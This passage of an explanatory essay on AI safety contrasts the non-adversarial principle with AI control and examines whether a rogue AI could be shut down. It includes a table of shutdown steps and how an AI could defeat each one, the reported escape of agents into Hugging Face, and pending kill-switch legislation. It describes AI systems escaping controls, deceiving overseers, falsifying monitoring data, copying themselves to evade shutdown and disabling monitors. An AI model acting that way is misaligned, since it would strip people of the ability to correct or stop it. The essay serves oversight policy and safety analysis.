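Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked with Soares on the 2015 paper, has long argued for a stricter standard. Under this standard, set out in the Alignment Forum's *Non-Adversarial Principle*, developers should design an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If they don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first try to build one that wouldn't misuse a connection. They should also plan as if it will soon get online anyway, and still not connect it.

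The principle's main analogy is the concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they don't treat it as a reason to let the core melt. Likewise, if an AI tried to escape and the guard stopped it, the developers should be shocked and look for the assumption that failed, rather than record a success for the guard and carry on.

Yudkowsky's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* applies the principle to off-switches. Ideally, the AI would want its off-switch to work and would report any damage to it. In practice, he suggests aiming for an AI that leaves safety measures alone, because an enthusiastic one might act on its own ideas about what the switch should do. He makes an exception for systems that rewrite their own code. These are a problem for any proposal based on indifference, because an AI that was merely indifferent to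 a safety measure might leave it out of the next version, much as a programmer deletes code that seems to do nothing.

Redwood Research and others have developed the opposite view, called AI control, which holds that imperfect designs with strong guards are the best option available. Because nobody can yet show that a highly capable model would be safe without a guard, they argue that developers should assume the model might be working against them and build guards that would work even then. They test a guard by having people or another model try hard to beat it. In the opening example, a good test of this kind would reveal the 50% miss rate instead of the misleading 1%.

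Halving the share of bad designs would lower the guarded risk from 5% to 2.5%, and so would halving the guard's miss rate against them, so the arithmetic doesn't favor either side. Supporters of strong guards can say that a miss rate is easier to measure, because a bad design may behave perfectly in tests of the design itself. Yudkowsky's side can answer that the measured rate may not hold for a more capable model, because people who test a guard can only try attacks they can think of, and the model may think of others.

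A guard is more reliable around a careless design than around one that works against it. Agent B, which would have wiped ten databases in 1,000 tasks, made careless mistakes and didn't try to get them past the filter, so a strong filter is a reasonable arrangement for an agent like that. If the agent were looking for commands the filter would miss, the filter's past miss rate would be a poor guide to its future one. The principle is most convincing for designs that work against their guards. A molten reactor core doesn't look for the weakest part of its shell, so the reactor comparison, if anything, understates how much more the design matters when it can act on its guard.

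The principle seems too strict as a condition for using any AI, since developers can't currently prove that their most capable models meet it. It works better as a rule about what to do after a stop. A company that catches its model trying to disable a monitor has learned that the model may belong to the bad 10%, and a better monitor doesn't change that.

### Whether anyone could stop an AI in time

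All of this assumes that someone could stop the system if they decided to. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, thought that an operator who controls the servers could do so easily. Outsiders would find it much harder. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut an AI system's electricity fast enough. They describe six steps that people could take, from the most precise to the bluntest:

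| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
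| Force a network disconnection | Internet and hosting companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the power | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is running abroad |

If each step failed independently one time in five, all six would fail in about one incident in 16,000. But if one incident in 100 involved a system capable of defeating all six, they would all fail in at least one incident in 100. Colgan and colleagues make this point without the numbers. A capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false monitoring data, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order. Several failures at once would then be "not a conjunction of bad luck" but something the system had tried to bring about.

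Backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power could help mainly with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials have identified. Cutting the power probably wouldn't work if an AI could move to other computers faster than people could issue an order. When companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time.

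*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stresses that there are many possible switches, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting an entire data center. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a customer who misuses a model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge could take several broad measures at once. Officials would have to find out where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure, and how to check that it had worked. Broad measures also cut off unrelated hospitals and businesses, so a false stop could do a lot of harm.

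Some developers want to take people out of this process. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor watching its agents. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automatic guard could act much faster than a committee. But if the monitor resembles the models it watches, the same trick or blind spot might defeat both.

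US lawmakers have focused on giving someone the authority to order a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Those companies would have to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure. A company could appeal, but it would have to comply in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

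The bill counts it as an incident when an AI interferes with a shutdown order or conceals its actions from a monitor, even if nobody is hurt. That is sensible, because both are evidence that the guard's past record no longer applies. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, where a developer would hope to see such behavior first. The breach at Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

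The bill might not cover the main scenario in the Brown report either, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented computers. The firm would probably earn too little from the system to fall under the bill, and the original developer, having no control over the adapted system, could not shut it down. More broadly, Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks that even who decides, and when a shutdown would be justified, remains dangerously unclear.

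Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, when Republican John Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January.
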